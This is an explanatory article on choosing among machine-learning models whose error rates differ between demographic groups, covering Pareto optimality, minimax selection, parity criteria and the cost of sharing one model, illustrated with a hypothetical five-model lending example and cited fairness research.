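# Pareto optimality and minimax selection in choosing between subgroup error trade-offs

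## Error rates by group and the problem of a shared model

Banks, hospitals and courts use models to predict outcomes such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will survive intensive care. Such a model usually makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and changing it to help one group often hurts another. Pareto optimality and minimax selection are two ideas for choosing a model in that situation. A model is Pareto optimal if no available alternative lowers one group's error without raising another's. The minimax rule then picks, from the Pareto optimal models, the one with the lowest error for its worst-served group.

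### Loss, group risk and the model class

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a guess about something unknown. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return "will repay" or "will default". A loss is a number that measures how bad a guess was. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Other losses treat some mistakes as worse than others. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* gives a credit example in which lending to someone who defaults costs six times what a repaid loan earns.

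The average loss over the members of one group is that group's risk. The average over everybody is the overall risk, and it is simply the group risks weighted by the size of each group. For a model h and two groups A and B with population shares p_A and p_B:

R(h) = p_A × R_A(h) + p_B × R_B(h)

The model class is the set of models the designer can choose from. It might contain every linear classifier, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant and compares the total with a cut-off, or every decision tree up to a certain size. "Best" always means best within the class, so the options may change if the designer gathers better data or switches to a richer method.

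A loss compares a model's prediction with the recorded outcome, so any faults in the record affect everything built on that loss. If the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, a low error rate shows only that the model predicts those outcomes well.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and a model class of five models.

| Model | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors | Gap (points) |
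|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10% | 30% | 80 | 60 | 140 | 20 |
| M2 | 12% | 24% | 96 | 48 | 144 | 12 |
| M3 | 17% | 20% | 136 | 40 | 176 | 3 |
| M4 | 20% | 20% | 160 | 40 | 200 | 0 |
| M5 | 15% | 26% | 120 | 52 | 172 | 11 |

### What average-error training does to a small group

Average-error training, usually called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the whole population. It is the standard procedure in machine learning. Here it picks M1, which makes 140 errors per 1,000 people, even though M1 is wrong for 30% of group B, three times the rate for group A.

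The runner-up, M2, makes 12 fewer errors than M1 in group B but 16 more in group A. Each error counts the same, so M1 is chosen because it makes four fewer errors in total. This result depends on the sizes of the groups. Moving from M1 to M2 raises group A's error rate by two percentage points and lowers group B's by six, which reduces the average error rate whenever group B makes up more than a quarter of the population. With 300 applicants in group B instead of 200, and the same five pairs of error rates, average-error training would choose M2.

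The same arithmetic applies during training. Most training methods adjust a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss on the training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of students' answers, points out that each group's contribution to a step is proportional to its share of the sample. In that paper's data, high-scoring answers by English-language learners made up less than 1% of all responses, so they had almost no influence on the trained model. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes the same tendency in regression, where the trained model should align more closely with the majority's pattern as the minority's share of the training data falls.

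*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example of how a shared model can fail one group. One measured feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. A positive value means "yes" for the majority and "no" for the minority. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group membership follows the majority's pattern, so it classifies every majority member correctly and every minority member incorrectly.

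Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, and measured its accuracy in eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Training to minimize average error gave 89.5% accuracy overall and 19.0% in the worst group. The 19.0% needs careful interpretation because the groups are defined partly by outcome. Deaths are the rarer outcome, so a model that seldom predicts death will have high average accuracy even though it is wrong about most of the patients who die. That is a serious fault in a model meant to predict deaths, but a different one from serving one ethnic group worse than another.

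The smaller group does not always have the higher error rate. On a standard income-prediction dataset in which women are 32% of the sample, Martinez and colleagues found that a linear model trained to minimize average error classified 92.3% of the women and 80.5% of the men correctly. A group's size determines how much its errors count in training, but its error rate also depends on how hard its members' outcomes are to predict from the available facts.

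### Why one model serves everyone

The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each group, which Dwork and colleagues call decoupling. In the five-model example, the lender would use M1 for group A and M3 (or M4) for group B, giving error rates of 10% and 20%. Decoupling removes much of the conflict between groups where it is lawful and data are plentiful, but often it is not possible.

The person applying the model has to know which group each individual belongs to and be allowed to act on it. US credit law restricts both. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits it. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars them from asking about these characteristics,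 with exceptions that include testing their own compliance and monitoring home loans. A mortgage lender may therefore hold group labels that a credit-card issuer lacks. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions also forbid using different classification methods for different groups in hiring. In the intensive-care example, nobody knows in advance which patients belong to the group that will die.

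In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) present a method whose finished model does not need protected attributes as inputs, which they count as an advantage. Training still requires those attributes, so a lender that is not allowed to ask for them has to get them another way. Lenders are also under less legal pressure to measure group risks. In April 2026, the CFPB finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate-impact analysis, the statistical search for unintended discrimination, under the main credit-discrimination statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

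Leaving out the group label does not make a model neutral between groups. *Classification* explains that many ordinary facts about a person correlate slightly with group membership, and a model can combine enough of them to recover the label almost exactly. However, without the label, we can't simply apply one rule to group A and another to group B.

Small groups can also benefit from a shared model. Two hundred people may be too few to train a good model on, but a shared model can learn patterns common to both groups from all 1,000. Martinez and colleagues argue for a single classifier partly for this reason. They add that if group membership is available at decision time, the designer can include it as an input, and with a rich enough model class the single model can then do whatever separate models could. Diana and colleagues point out that separate models also require groups with no members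 in common, whereas the same applicant belongs to a racial group, a sex and an age band at once.

However, sharing data does not spread the remaining error evenly. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when one predictor serves two groups, the same estimation error from a finite sample can raise one group's expected risk more than the other's, because the groups differ in the inputs to the prediction.

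### Parity criteria

Most early work on fairness in machine learning took the gap between groups as the thing to fix. A parity criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups, and three versions come up constantly:

- Equal selection rates: the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equal error rates: the model is wrong equally often in each group. A stricter form requires both kinds of mistake, approving people who will default and refusing people who would repay, to be equally frequent.
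- Equal true positive rates: among the people who would in fact repay, the same share in each group gets a loan.

In the five-model example, only M4 has equal error rates. The table has too little information to check the other two criteria, which depend on whom each model approves as well as how often it is wrong.

The criteria can conflict sharply on real data. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve figures from 2003 on the credit scores and later payment records of 174,047 people, about 77% of them white and 10% Black. When score cut-offs were chosen only to maximise profit, under the six-to-one cost assumption, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers. Equalising the approval rates instead gave Black borrowers a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian borrowers. This rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who will fall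 behind on their payments, and a loan is of doubtful benefit to someone who cannot repay it.

The main argument for equal error rates is that higher error rates may fall on groups that are already disadvantaged. A lender that has to publish a gap in error rates between groups also has a reason to collect better data. The main worry is that a designer can close the gap by making the model worse for the better-served group.

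### Two trade-offs with one name

Writers on the subject use "fairness-accuracy trade-off" for two different things.

One trade-off is between the accuracy of one group and that of another. Switching from model M1 to M2 lowers group A's accuracy by two points and raises group B's by six. A graph of this trade-off has an axis for each group, so a reader can see which group loses accuracy and which gains it.

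The other graph plots overall accuracy against the size of a gap. M1 has 14% error overall and a gap of 20 points, while M4 has 20% error and no gap. *Classification* reports a real example from the credit-score data, where a single cut-off for everyone earned more profit than equalising both kinds of error, which in turn earned more than equalising approval rates.

Mixing the two up leads to mistakes, as a comparison of M3 with M4 shows. Moving from M3 to M4 raises group A's error rate from 17% to 20% and leaves group B's at 20%, so it harms group A without helping group B. On the second graph, overall error rises from 17.6% to 20% and the three-point gap disappears, which looks like a trade of accuracy for fairness. A designer who looks only at these two summaries of the group risks can miss that group B gains nothing.

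Pareto optimality and minimax selection work directly on the list of group risks, so the trade-off that matters for them is between groups. Overall accuracy is a secondary consideration. For instance, Diana and colleagues ask how much overall accuracy a designer must give up to keep every group's error below a chosen ceiling.

### From equal rates to separate objectives

In the 1960s and 1970s, decades before the debate about fairness in machine learning, researchers on educational and employment testing in the United States argued over several criteria closely related to modern parity criteria. Under T. Anne Cleary's criterion, the most influential, a test score was fair if knowing a person's group did not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the score. The debate had largely died down by the end of the 1970s, without agreement on which definition to prefer.

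Interest in error rates by group revived in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed the finding. In the same year, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published methods for equalising error rates and true positive rates. Dwork and colleagues credit two independent papers with showing that no model can equalise both false positive and false negative rates across groups and also make its predictions equally reliable in every group, unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome.

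In 2017, Dwork and colleagues described an "inherent tradeoff" between accuracy on one group and accuracy on another when a single model from a limited class has to serve both. They proposed decoupling, which trains a separate model for each group, together with a joint loss in which the designer must specify how much accuracy a given amount of parity is worth.

In *Pareto-Efficient Fairness for Skewed Subgroup Data*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) proposed choosing among the Pareto optimal combinations of group accuracies. They contrasted this with earlier work that traded overall accuracy against violations of a fairness constraint. In their example, the best model with equal accuracies is right 60% of the time for both groups, while another available model is right 71% of the time for one group and 63% for the other. Their short workshop paper included experiments on synthetic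 data and one census dataset.

Martinez and colleagues generalized the idea in 2020. They treated each group's risk as a separate objective, considered only Pareto optimal models, and selected the one with the lowest worst-group risk. They limited the proposal to problems where the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. Within the year, Diana and colleagues extended it from classification to predicting numerical quantities and to overlapping groups. They also gave algorithms with a proof of convergence, which the earlier method lacked.

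## What it means for a model to be on the Pareto front

Pareto optimality comes from economics, where a situation is Pareto optimal if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian engineer and economist who used the idea in his work on efficiency and income distribution. Machine learning researchers apply the same test to models instead of situations, and to groups instead of people.

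### Domination, the front and weak optimality

Martinez and colleagues build their definition on a comparison between two models. A model h′ dominates a model h if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. In symbols, with R_g for the risk of group g:

R_g(h′) ≤ R_g(h) for every group g, and R_g(h′) < R_g(h) for at least one group g

The Pareto front is the set of models in the class that no other model in the class dominates. A model is Pareto optimal if it belongs to that set.

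In the five-model example, M2 dominates M5 because its error rate is lower for both group A (12% against 15%) and group B (24% against 26%). M3 dominates M4, which is worse for group A and no better for group B. The front consists of M1, M2 and M3 because no model dominates any of them. M1 has a lower error rate for group A than any other model. The only model better than M2 for group A is M1, which is worse for group B. No model is better than M3 for group B, and the only one that matches it, M4, is worse for group A.

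A model h is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model h′ in the class has a lower error rate for every group, that is, R_g(h′) < R_g(h) for every g. M4 passes this test because no model gets group B's error rate below 20%. M5 fails it. The weak and strict tests differ only in how they treat ties, but here the tie involves the one model with equal error rates. A lender who checked only that no model was better for both groups would keep M4. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) defines the two notions separately. Some papers are looser. For example, *What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019) calls a model Pareto efficient when no other performs better across all the groups, which is literally the weak definition.

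The Pareto front is appealing because, if a model h is on it, no other model in the class can lower one group's risk without raising another's. A model that lowered group A's risk and raised no other group's would dominate h, so h would not be on the front.

Average-error training also guarantees a model on the Pareto front, provided that it finds the lowest average and every group has members. A model that dominated M1 would make fewer errors in one group and no more in the other, so its total would be below M1's 140, and average-error training would have chosen it instead. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, reach the same conclusion from a general result about weighted sums of group losses. Being on the front therefore doesn't show that a designer has done anything for the worse-served group.

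### What the comparison depends on

Whether a model is on the front depends on which other models are in the class. If the lender's class did not contain M3, M4 would be on the front, because M1, M2 and M5 are all worse for group B. Group A's 20% error rate would then look necessary to bring group B's down to 20%. Adding a model can take others off the front. For example, a model with error rates of 9% and 18% would dominate all five.

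Martinez and colleagues note that groups may have different risks even when each already has the lowest risk the inputs allow. A designer can then equalise the risks only by making the model worse for at least one group or by improving the inputs, for example with new information about the applicants.

Property tax assessment in the United States provides large-scale evidence that better inputs can improve two objectives at once. Local assessors often estimate home values from sparse records, so their estimates drift towards the local average. They overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, assembled data on 26 million sales and simulated assessment models county by county, training on older sales and testing on the most recent year. Adding property features improved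 accuracy in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay tax in the same proportion to value, so the study does not measure error rates by group. It does show that the models people actually use may be far from the point where two objectives conflict. Smith and colleagues leave open whether assessment models would eventually reach a front where accuracy and fairness conflict.

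Whether one model dominates another also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose M2's 48 errors in group B consist of 20 loans to people who default and 28 refusals of people who would have repaid, while M5's 52 errors consist of 6 such loans and 46 such refusals. If a bad loan counts six times as much as a wrongful refusal, M2's total loss in group B is 148 and M5's is 82, so M2 no longer dominates M5. A change in the applicants can also change which models dominate, because each group's risk is an average over a particular population.

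The choice of groups also affects which models are on the front. Suppose group A contains 400 younger and 400 older applicants. M2's 12% error rate might be 6% for the younger applicants and 18% for the older ones, while M5's 15% might be 16% for the younger and 14% for the older. If group A is split by age, making three groups instead of two, M5 joins the front because it is better than M2 for the older applicants. Splitting groups can add models to the front but can never remove one. A model that dominates another on the finer list of groups also dominates it on the coarser list, because the risk of a large group is the weighted average of the risks of its parts.

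An audit that checks race and sex separately can therefore miss a loss to women of one race, for example. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) examined cases where a fairness method had narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point on US census data. In 69.9% of them, results for groups defined by race and sex together got worse, either because the gap widened or because accuracy fell in the worst-served group. However, two ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Almost all of the excess over that baseline came from one method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group.

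The list of groups also affects the trained model. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some choices of groups raised overall test performance by more than 0.07, and others lowered it by up to 0.08. Some produced a worse model than simply minimizing average error would have.

### Individuals can lose when their group gains

In economics, a Pareto improvement leaves no person worse off, but here it means only that no group's average error rises. When the lender replaces M5 with M2, errors in group B fall from 52 to 48. M2 might correct four of M5's mistakes and make no new ones, or it might correct 20 and make 16 new ones. In the second case, 16 applicants whom M5 judged correctly are worse off, even though M2 dominates M5. These new mistakes are called negative flips, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) aims to reduce them in image classifiers.

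These flips may not be spread evenly across groups. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) compares models of nearly equal accuracy and finds that even a small tolerance for lost accuracy allows many individual predictions to change. Optimising for fairness tends to change predictions for members of the smaller group, because each of them has more effect on the group's average. In the lender's case, one flipped prediction can change group B's error rate by half a percentage point, but group A's by only an eighth of a point.

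Earlier work raised the related problem of arbitrariness, where several equally good models disagree about the same person. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) showed that methods for improving group fairness can increase this disagreement while the group and accuracy figures look good. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) added that a correction for gender bias may leave out some people entirely, such as older people.

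Treating every applicant as a separate group would remove this problem but make domination very rare. M2 would then dominate M5 only if it correctly classified every applicant that M5 did, and at least one more.

### Very unequal models can be on the front

M1 is on the front even though it is wrong three times as often for group B as for group A. Balashankar and colleagues give a more extreme case using synthetic data. The model that is best for one group is right 83% of the time for that group and 55% for the other, which is little better than chance. The model that is best for the other group scores 63% and 77%. Both are Pareto optimal, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either of them or any model in between.

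Their own proposal, Pareto-efficient fairness, adds a way of choosing. For each group it measures a shortfall from the best accuracy that any available model achieves for that group:

shortfall of g = 1 − (accuracy for g) ÷ (best available accuracy for g)

It then picks the model on the front whose shortfalls vary least between groups. In the lender's example, the best available accuracy is 90% for group A (from M1) and 80% for group B (from M3 or M4).

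| Model | Shortfall, A | Shortfall, B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5 |
| M2 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 2.8 |
| M3 | 7.8% | 0% | 7.8 |
| M5 (not on the front) | 5.6% | 7.5% | 1.9 |

The rule picks M2, whereas the minimax rule would pick M3. The restriction to the front is needed to exclude models like M5, whose shortfalls are more nearly equal than M2's only because it serves both groups worse. Finding every model on the front is difficult in practice, so Balashankar and colleagues train with a penalty that combines the variance of the shortfalls with their total. Including the total raises the penalty for models like M5.

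### "No unnecessary harm"

Martinez and colleagues say that a classifier on the front does "no unnecessary harm". They had introduced the idea a year earlier with healthcare in mind, where avoiding harm to patients is a core principle. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) shows that the harm to some groups can still be large. For intensive-care predictions, it compares training to minimize average error with a method that aims for the model on the front with the smallest gap between groups. With the second method, accuracy was lower for white patients over 55 who survived (74.6%, down from 97.9%), the largest group at 56.7% of the sample, and higher for white patients over 55 who died (72.5%, up from 23.4%).

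That may well be a good trade-off in a model meant to predict deaths. But calling the survivors' loss necessary means only that no model in the class could have avoided it without raising another group's risk. The gain may not be worth the loss, and a hospital with better records might not have faced the same choice. A great deal of harm can count as necessary in this sense only because the designer collected little data or tried a narrow range of models.

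Other researchers define harm differently. In *Fairness without Harm* (2019), which Martinez and colleagues cite, Ustun, Liu and Parkes train a separate classifier for each group. They require that most members of each group prefer their own classifier both to a shared one that ignores group membership and to any other group's. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) continues that line of work. Han and colleagues instead say that a model harms a group if the group's risk is higher than it would be under a baseline predictor, such as one that gives everyone the same average prediction.

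The baseline sense and the Pareto sense can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the lender currently uses M5. Switching to M1 replaces a dominated model with a Pareto optimal one, yet it raises group B's error rate from 26% to 30%. Of the models on the front, only M2 improves on M5 for both groups. It is therefore a mistake to equate Pareto optimality with "first do no harm", as *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) does in a method for choosing environmental policies for power plants. Pareto optimality means only that no other available model would lower one group's error rate without raising the other's. To check whether a switch would leave either group worse off, the lender has to compare each group's error rate under the new model with its current one.

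### The front between accuracy and a gap

Many fairness papers draw their Pareto front on the other graph, which plots overall accuracy against a gap. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) define the front using the gap between two groups' positive prediction rates. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate, has at least as small a gap, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The table applies the same definition to the gap in error rates.

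| Model | Average error | Gap (points) | On the front of group risks? | On the front of average error and gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 14.0% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| M2 | 14.4% | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| M5 | 17.2% | 11 | No, M2 dominates it | Yes |
| M3 | 17.6% | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| M4 | 20.0% | 0 | No, M3 dominates it | Yes |

Each step down the table raises the average error and narrows the gap, so all five models are on the second front. Moving from M2 to M5 counts as a trade-off on this front because it narrows the gap by one point, even though it makes the model worse for both groups.

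The same thing happens with real data. Tanji and colleagues trained models to predict employment on three samples of US census data, using an unfairness penalty of varying strength. In all three samples, the resulting models were far from the Pareto front of losses for men and women, so some other model would have had a lower loss for one sex without a higher loss for the other.

Another frontier counts a smaller gap between the groups' risks as a gain, along with a lower risk for either group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows that, with two groups, this frontier is the same as the front of group risks if each group's risk is no higher than the other's under the model that minimizes its own risk. The lender's case doesn't meet this condition, because group B has the higher error rate even under M3, its best model.

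Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, derived the form of decision rules on the second kind of front. They use the decision-maker's average utility in place of accuracy, and a fairness score that depends on the average benefit to each group's members, such as the gap between those averages. They consider every possible rule for yes-or-no decisions, including rules that use group membership. They prove that every Pareto optimal rule applies a single cut-off in each group to the probability of success, such as the probability that an applicant will repay, and that the cut-off may differ between groups.

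The proof starts with a rule that does not use a cut-off in some group. We can always move acceptances in that group from people at one probability level to people at another so that the group's average benefit stays the same and the decision-maker's utility rises. The fairness score does not change, so the new rule dominates the old one.

Wilms and Heitz show that the optimal rule can accept only people below a cut-off, instead of the usual rule of accepting everyone above it. In their example, a treatment gives a benefit of 1 to people who have a disease and −1 to people who don't, because of its side effects. The decision-maker gains 1 for treating a sick person and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule treats everyone whose probability of being sick is above one third. If the gap in average benefit between the groups must be smaller than 0.18,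 the best rule treats members of one group only if their probability of being sick is below a cut-off.

The payoffs explain this odd result. One way to narrow the gap is to reduce the average benefit of the better-off group. Refusing to treat a member who is certain to be sick removes one unit of benefit and lowers the decision-maker's utility by one unit. Refusing someone with a 60% chance of being sick removes only 0.2 units of benefit but lowers utility by 0.4, twice as much per unit of benefit removed. The decision-maker therefore loses the least utility for a given reduction in the gap by turning away the people who need treatment most, even though this helps nobody in the other group.

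This can happen with the gap in average benefit only when the same decision helps some people and harms others. If the fairness score is the gap in selection rates, every acceptance counts as an equal benefit, and the optimal rules always accept people above the cut-off. The theorem also covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to a requirement that false positive and false negative rates both be equal. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), a later paper, also uses threshold rules to estimate the front between accuracy and a gap.

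Removing the group label does not necessarily prevent group-specific cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing algorithm that predicts income without using the group label. Once it had reduced the gap in selection rates to about five percentage points, its decisions were close to those produced by a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other.

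## Why groups have to trade off, and when they do not

With a separate model for each group, the lender could have error rates of 10% in group A (from M1) and 20% in group B (from M3). The pair (10%, 20%) is the utopia point, which gives the lowest risk each group could get if the lender chose the model for that group alone. None of the five models achieves both rates, so a lender that uses one model for both groups has to trade one group's errors against the other's.

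The utopia point can be unattainable for several reasons. People with the same recorded features may have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, so no single prediction suits them all. The model class may not contain a model that suits both groups, or it may contain one that the designer has too little data to find.

### The cost of one prediction for two groups

Suppose that the lender can use any rule at all and has unlimited data, so that any conflict must come from the features. Martinez and colleagues derived the best shared predictor for this setting. Each group a has a group weight μ_a, the number by which the designer multiplies that group's risk before adding the risks into one training objective. For a person with features x, the predictor that minimises the weighted sum gives outcome y the probability

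h(y | x) = Σ_a μ_a p(x | a) p(y | x, a) ÷ Σ_a μ_a p(x | a)

Here p(y | x, a) is the true probability of y among members of group a with features x, and p(x | a) is how common those features are in group a. The shared prediction is therefore a weighted average of the groups' own best predictions. A group counts for more if the designer gives it a larger weight, or if a larger share of its members have those features.

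The formula holds for two standard losses, Brier loss and cross-entropy. Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. Cross-entropy depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The formula holds for Brier loss because the weighted average of several numbers minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to them, and with an unlimited model class the designer can take that average separately for every x.

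Each group's Brier risk then splits into two parts:

R_a = (risk of group a's own best predictor) + (average squared distance between that predictor and the shared one)

The first part is unavoidable with the given features, because even someone who knew the true probabilities could not say which applicants would default. The second part is the extra error caused by sharing, and the group weights affect only this part.

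Suppose a particular combination of income, debts and payment history is equally common in both groups, but 90% of applicants with it repay in group A and 30% in group B. The unavoidable loss for these applicants is 0.18 in group A and 0.42 in group B, and any loss beyond that depends on the weights.

| Group weights (A, B) | Predicted chance of repayment | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | Total loss, A | Total loss, B |
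|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.029 | 0.461 | 0.209 | 0.881 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The weights in the top row are the groups' population shares, so the resulting prediction, 0.78, minimises average loss. It is accurate for these applicants taken together, but it is 12 points too low for group A and 48 points too high for group B. Because the loss squares these distances, group B's excess loss is 16 times as large as group A's. Equal weights make the excess losses equal, but group B still has the higher total loss because its outcomes are less certain. Any prediction between 0.3 and 0.9 is on the Pareto front for these applicants, since moving it closer to one group's true rate moves it away from the other's.

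How common the features are in each group can matter more than the group weights. Suppose 2% of group A and 10% of group B have this profile, or 16 and 20 applicants. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.57, slightly closer to group B's rate than to group A's.

Whether different probabilities cause a conflict also depends on the loss. If the lender needs only a yes-or-no prediction and counts errors, repayment rates of 90% in group A and 60% in group B cause no conflict, because "will repay" is the better guess for both groups. Rates of 90% and 30% do cause a conflict, because "will repay" is wrong for 10% of these applicants in group A and 70% in group B, while "will not repay" is wrong for 90% and 30%.

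Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, give a hypothetical example of how the same fact can have opposite implications for two groups. Frequent changes of address might be a good sign in high-income borrowers, who mostly move for new opportunities, and a bad sign in low-income borrowers, who mostly move because of evictions. A lender that sees the number of moves but not the income bracket has to misjudge one group or the other.

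### When the front shrinks to the utopia point

Martinez and colleagues identify two conditions under which groups can share a model without any group doing worse than it would with its own. One is that, among people with the same features, group membership doesn't help predict the outcome. The best prediction for those people is then the same in every group, so averaging the groups' predictions gives that same prediction, whatever the weights.

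The other condition is that the features reveal the group. If only members of group B have a certain profile, the formula returns group B's own best prediction for it. Features that nearly reveal the group give nearly the same result. Suppose the group weights are equal and our profile occurs in 9% of group B and 1% of group A. The shared prediction is 0.36, which gives group B's applicants an excess loss of only 0.007 and group A's an excess loss of 0.58. That error is serious for the few members of group A with this profile, but it adds less than 0.006 to group A's average risk.

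Under either condition, the front contains only the utopia point. When neither holds, the conflict depends on how much the groups' features overlap and how much outcome probabilities differ between groups for people with the same features. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) measure this conflict by the "benefit-of-splitting", which is the worse-served group's loss under the best shared model minus the worse-served group's loss when each group has its own best model. Their main losses measure the distance between a prediction and the true probability, which excludes the error no model can avoid. The benefit is largest when the groups have similar features but different outcome probabilities. If the features have the same distribution in both groups and the loss is the absolute distance, the benefit is half the average difference in outcome probability. For a population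 made up entirely of applicants like ours, it would be half of 0.6, or 0.3. More data or a richer model class would not reduce that figure, so the lender would need more informative features.

Group identity is one such feature. Liang, Lu and Mu prove that the feasible set, meaning the error pairs a designer can achieve, is a rectangle when the inputs reveal the group (published in a version by Liang, Lu and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2026). Suppose the best rules using group identity are wrong for 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Reversing every prediction gives error rates of 90% and 80%, and choosing at random between a rule and its reverse gives any rate in between. Since the designer can set each group's rule independently, any achievable rate for group A can be paired with any achievable rate for group B. The corner at (10%, 20%) is therefore the utopia point and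 the only point on the Pareto front.

Liang and colleagues also count a smaller gap between the groups' error rates as an improvement, so their frontier adds the edge of the rectangle from (10%, 20%) to (20%, 20%), along which group A's errors rise and group B's stay the same. They conclude that access to group identity never raises the error of the group that was worse off without it, however the designer balances accuracy against equality.

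This result assumes that the designer may use group identity, knows the true probabilities and can choose any rule. US credit law bars lenders from using race or sex, although Wang and colleagues note that it allows some use of age. Other inputs can stand in for group identity when it is missing. Liang and colleagues cite research in which purchase data identified people's gender almost perfectly.

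### Unequal errors without a trade-off

Reaching the lender's utopia point would end the trade-off, but group B's error rate would still be twice group A's, a gap of ten points. The gap could remain simply because group B's outcomes are harder to predict from the facts the lender records.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the given features. Bias is the extra error that occurs when the training method's typical prediction differs from the best one, for example because a straight line cannot follow a curve. Variance is the extra error that occurs because a model trained on one sample differs from the typical model. The three add up for squared loss, but for error rates the sum needs correction factors because an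 unstable model is sometimes right by accident.

If noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors in both only if the designer obtains more information or accepts more bias or variance than the best predictor has. Chen and colleagues argue that designers should look for better data and models before accepting the extra bias or variance.

On census records of 32,561 people, a model predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year had an error rate 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, give or take 6.9. One method of estimating noise put the lowest achievable error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, which suggests that much of the gap came from noise. But another method gave overlapping ranges, and noise is hard to estimate with many features.

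More data narrowed some of the differences. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated from the trend that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four percentage points in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates.

They also looked for cases where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in all other occupations, where it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Perhaps the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories could reduce the gap without making the model worse for men.

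Differences in how common the outcome is do not always explain unequal error rates. In a study of 25,879 intensive-care patients, death rates were similar for Hispanic patients (10.3%) and Black patients (10.9%), but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. White patients did not have the lowest error rate, although they made up 71% of the sample.

### When the model class is too limited

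Knowing the group helps only if the model can use it. In the earlier case, a positive value of one feature means "yes" for the majority and "no" for the minority. Dwork and colleagues show that adding the group label to a linear classifier does not solve this problem. The classifier gives each feature a single weight, so the label can move the cut-off for one group but cannot reverse the effect of the other feature. No linear classifier is right more than half the time in both groups, even though a separate linear classifier for each group would be perfect.

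The "cost of coupling" of a model class is the largest possible difference, over all populations, between the lowest average loss with one model shared by all groups and the lowest average loss with a separate model from the same class for each group. It is at least 1/4 for linear regression with squared loss, and for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size with the error rate as the loss. These are worst cases, and many real populations would show a much smaller difference. With yes-or-no features, decision trees of unlimited size have no cost of coupling, because they can split on the group label and then treat each group separately.

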